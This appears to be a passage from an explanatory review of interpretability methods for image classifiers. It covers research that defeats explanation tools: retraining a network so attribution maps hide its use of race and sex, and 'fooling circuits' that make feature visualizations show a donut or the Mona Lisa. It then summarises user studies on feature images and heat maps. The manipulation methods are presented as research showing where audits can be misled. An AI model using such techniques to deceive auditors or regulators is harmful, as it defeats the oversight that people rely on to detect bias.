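They also trained a network to predict people's incomes. LRP gave high importance to race and sex. They then retrained the network so that this importance disappeared from the map, while its accuracy stayed essentially the same. A regulator who relied on the map would see no sign of bias. Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the retrained network still used race and sex, because its weights had changed. The regulator could test this more directly by changing race and sex in people's records and checking whether the predicted incomes change.

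### Feature images of the wrong thing

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, did something similar with feature images. They built a *fooling circuit*, a small set of connected units that makes one unit respond to feathers in photographs while its feature image shows a donut. It has these parts:

1. Unit F responds to feathers, and unit D responds to donuts. Both already exist in the network.
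2. Unit E is a new classifier that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthetic image.
3. Unit B passes on D's activation when E is 0, and unit C passes on F's activation when E is 1. Otherwise they output zero.
4. Unit A adds the outputs of B and C.

If k is a very large number, this amounts to

A = max(D − kE, 0) + max(F − k(1 − E), 0).

For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. Making a feature image starts with noise and produces only synthetic pictures, so E stays at 0 and A equals D. The search for the picture that activates A most therefore produces an image of a donut.

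The researchers could shuffle all the feature images by copying this circuit to every unit in the last layer of the Inception-V1 classifier. The classifier's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent, because unit E correctly distinguished photographs from synthetic images 99.5 per cent of the time. They could also replace the donut unit with one that responds to any picture they chose, such as the Mona Lisa.

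A second method, which needs no such classifier, relies on feature images usually activating units far more strongly than photographs do. The researchers added units that stay inactive until activation exceeds the highest level any photograph produced. In one layer of another network, these units made all 512 feature images nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

Both tricks require access to the model. Geirhos and colleagues present them mainly to prove that a feature image can be unrelated to what a unit does with photographs, but a company could use them to mislead an outside auditor. The auditor might notice that unit A's feature image shows a donut while the photographs that activate it most show feathers. That comparison can also mislead, because other researchers have found ways to manipulate which photographs activate a unit most.

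### Different paths through a normal network

Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether an ordinary network, with no fooling circuit, also processes feature images and photographs differently. They made feature images for the units in Inception-V1's last layer, where each unit corresponds to one label. If the feature image for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

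For each layer, the researchers calculated the rank correlation s between the activations for a feature image and for photographs with the same label. They then rescaled it as

(s − s_different) / (s_same − s_different),

where s_same is the correlation between two photographs with the same label and s_different is the correlation between photographs with different labels. A result of 1 means that the feature image resembles a cat photograph as much as another cat photograph does. A result of 0 means that it resembles one no more than a photograph of an airplane does.

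The result was close to 0 in the first two-thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, because a feature image can have unusual colours or textures and still show a cat. The low values in the middle layers are more concerning, since some of those units respond to parts of objects.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the correlation covers all the units in a layer, including those that respond to the background of a photograph or have little effect on the score for "cat". A feature image could activate the few units that matter most and still have a low correlation. Researchers could test this by changing those units' activations and measuring the effect on the score.

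### What a maximum can reveal

The third part of the paper is a mathematical argument. A feature image approximates the input that activates a unit most, and the same method can also find the input that activates it least. Suppose someone knows both inputs and both activations, f_max and f_min. They could predict that every other image produces an activation halfway between the two, and they would never be wrong by more than

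(f_max − f_min)/2.

This prediction ignores what the pictures show. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of reading the two pictures can guarantee a smaller error than this prediction does, or even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Images with just two pixels show why. Let each pixel's brightness, x₁ or x₂, run from 0 to 1, and consider the units

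f = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and g = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂.

The units f and g both reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their feature images are identical. But when only the first pixel is white, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. These units are about as simple as possible, and units in a real network can differ in far more ways between their extremes.

Someone can predict a unit's response exactly if it is constant, or if the input is a single number and the response is a straight line, because two points determine a line. If they know that the response changes slowly enough between images, they can at least tell whether a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

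The theorem shows that a feature image alone can't establish how a unit responds to real images, not that feature images are usually uninformative. A trained unit that responds strongly to a synthetic cat may well respond to most real cats, but somebody has to test this on photographs.

### Predicting which part of a photograph matters

Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, who developed the most widely used method in 2017, made a good case that feature images can help separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. Researchers can also look at the photographs that activate a unit most, but dogs' eyes, for example, nearly always appear with dogs' faces. Photographs may therefore not reveal which of the two activates the unit, while a feature image could show just an eye.

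In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues recruited 323 people online to test whether feature images help people predict how hiding part of a photograph changes a unit's activation. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images for a unit in Inception-V1, then two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch hiding a different part. One patch reduced the unit's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. The participant had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

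The main results come from 50 online participants for each type of reference image. The study's two lead researchers also took the test to show how well experts could do. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Reference images | Online participants, % correct | Experts, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Feature images | 67 | 69 |
| Photographs | 67 | 73 |
| Both | 67 | 68 |
| Photographs with all but one patch blurred | 66 | 70 |
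| None | 60 | 62 |

Feature images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Without any reference images, always choosing the copy in which the patch hid the plainer area gave the right answer 63 per cent of the time. In an earlier study by the same group, people judged which of two different photographs activated a unit more, and reference photographs helped them more than feature images did.

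The task uses a square patch of fixed size, which may hide both an eye and much of the face, so the test could miss some of the precision that feature images are meant to provide. Results varied greatly between units. One unit clearly responded to a yellow and black pattern, while for another the reference images gave hardly any clue about what it responded to.

With this much variation, a few striking examples in a published figure are a poor guide to the rest. Zimmermann and colleagues avoided this by choosing their units at random. They also tested whether feature images add anything that photographs don't already show. Researchers often confirm what a feature image shows by looking at photographs that activate the same unit, and in those cases the photographs alone might have been enough.

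Olah and his co-authors warned that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Geirhos and colleagues quote this warning and also consider feature images useful for exploring a network, as long as researchers confirm their findings by other means.

### Predicting a model's decisions

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested whether heat maps help people predict a classifier's answers. They recruited 1,150 people online, and 723 passed the checks for careful participation. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Most participants saw heat maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests, so the maps couldn't reveal the answers.

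There were three scenarios:

- *Huskies and wolves:* the classifier had learned to use the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- *Leaves:* the classifier distinguished two plant families that most people can't tell apart.
- *Foxes:* the classifier confused red foxes with kit foxes, and half of its answers were wrong.

The utility score is roughly the accuracy of participants who saw a heat map divided by the accuracy of those who saw none, so a score above 1 means the map helped. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement. The control map marked the parts of a photograph that tend to attract people's attention and contained no information about the classifier.

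| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The occlusion method covers one part of the photograph at a time and records how much the score falls.

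Heat maps worked best for finding the bias. With Grad-CAM, participants correctly predicted 84 per cent of the classifier's answers in the last test, compared with 63 per cent without a map. But Grad-CAM gave the lowest score on foxes, where no map helped. A method's success in one scenario therefore doesn't reliably predict how useful it will be in another.

### Why usefulness and faithfulness diverge

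Colin and colleagues compared these results with a common measure of faithfulness, which is how much the classifier's score falls when the most highlighted pixels are deleted. Methods that scored higher on this measure were no more useful to people, and some of the least useful in the first two scenarios were among the most faithful.

A faithful explanation can be useless because people can't apply it. A complete list of a network's weights leaves nothing out, but nobody could use it to predict the network's answers. A heat map is easier to read, but it shows where the evidence is without showing what it is. The location is nearly enough for huskies and wolves, because if the maps keep highlighting snow, participants can learn which answer goes with snow. For foxes, a map might highlight the ears without showing whether their size, shape or colour made the difference.

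To test this explanation, Colin and colleagues measured how alike the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. The maps helped less when the regions looked more alike. Similar-looking evidence is a plausible reason for the failure on foxes, but this comparison can't establish it, because it covers six methods in only three scenarios, which differ in many other ways.

A useful explanation can also be unfaithful, like the word highlights in the introduction that helped users but misrepresented the model. A map that always highlights snow helps people predict nearly all of a classifier's answers, even if the classifier used the ears for one photograph. That map might be good enough for a developer who wants to find a bias in the training data, but not for someone who wants to know why the classifier misclassified that photograph.

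Part of the mismatch may come from the measure of faithfulness. Deleting pixels can itself do harm, as replacing ThinkMorph's drawings with noise did. The measure must also fill the deleted area with something, such as gray, which favours heat-map methods that use the same filling in their calculations.

### More recognizable feature images

Newer feature images are much easier to recognize. The *VITAL* method starts with a set of real photographs, either from the class in question or chosen because parts of them strongly activate the unit being studied. It then adjusts a synthetic picture until the activations in several of the network's layers have about the same distribution as for the photographs, whereas older methods look for the picture that activates the unit most. For units inside the network, it gives more weight to activations that affect the chosen unit. This keeps grass out of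 the picture for a unit that responds to animals' ears, even if most of the photographs contain grass.

Görgün and colleagues tested whether CLIP could identify the class of each picture. For the classifier ResNet50, CLIP correctly identified 66.6 per cent of the *VITAL* pictures and 69.1 per cent of real photographs, but only 6.7 per cent of the pictures made with the method of Olah and colleagues. Participants in a 58-person study also rated the *VITAL* pictures higher than those from older methods and described them more accurately.

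These results show that the pictures are plausible. Participants rated or described them, whereas participants in Zimmermann and colleagues' study had to predict how a unit would respond to a new photograph.

The design of *VITAL* also gives a reason for caution. To draw a picture for a class, the basic version matches activations in earlier layers to those for photographs of that class. It doesn't use the last layer's weights, which turn those activations into a class score, so randomizing those weights would leave the picture unchanged. The classifier assigned 99.9 per cent of the ResNet50 pictures to the right class. This is a fair check because the method had not directly maximized the class score, but a typical photograph of the class would probably pass this check too.

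Researchers can still use the pictures to decide what to test. One of the units most relevant to the class "pineapple" produced an image of several fruits together, and Görgün and colleagues suspect the network had learned to associate pineapples with groups of fruit. Researchers could check this by comparing the network's scores for single pineapples and for groups, then disabling the unit to see whether the difference disappears.

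Some work from 2026 relies more on tests of this kind. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) looks for circuits in image classifiers and judges them by how well they reproduce the whole network's performance. It also tests whether researchers can use them to make the network harder to fool with misleading text in an image. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for circuits that are mathematically guaranteed to behave like the full network, even when the input changes slightly. It includes Grad-CAM maps for a few circuits that classify traffic signs, but describes them as an informal addition, and the guarantees do not depend on them.
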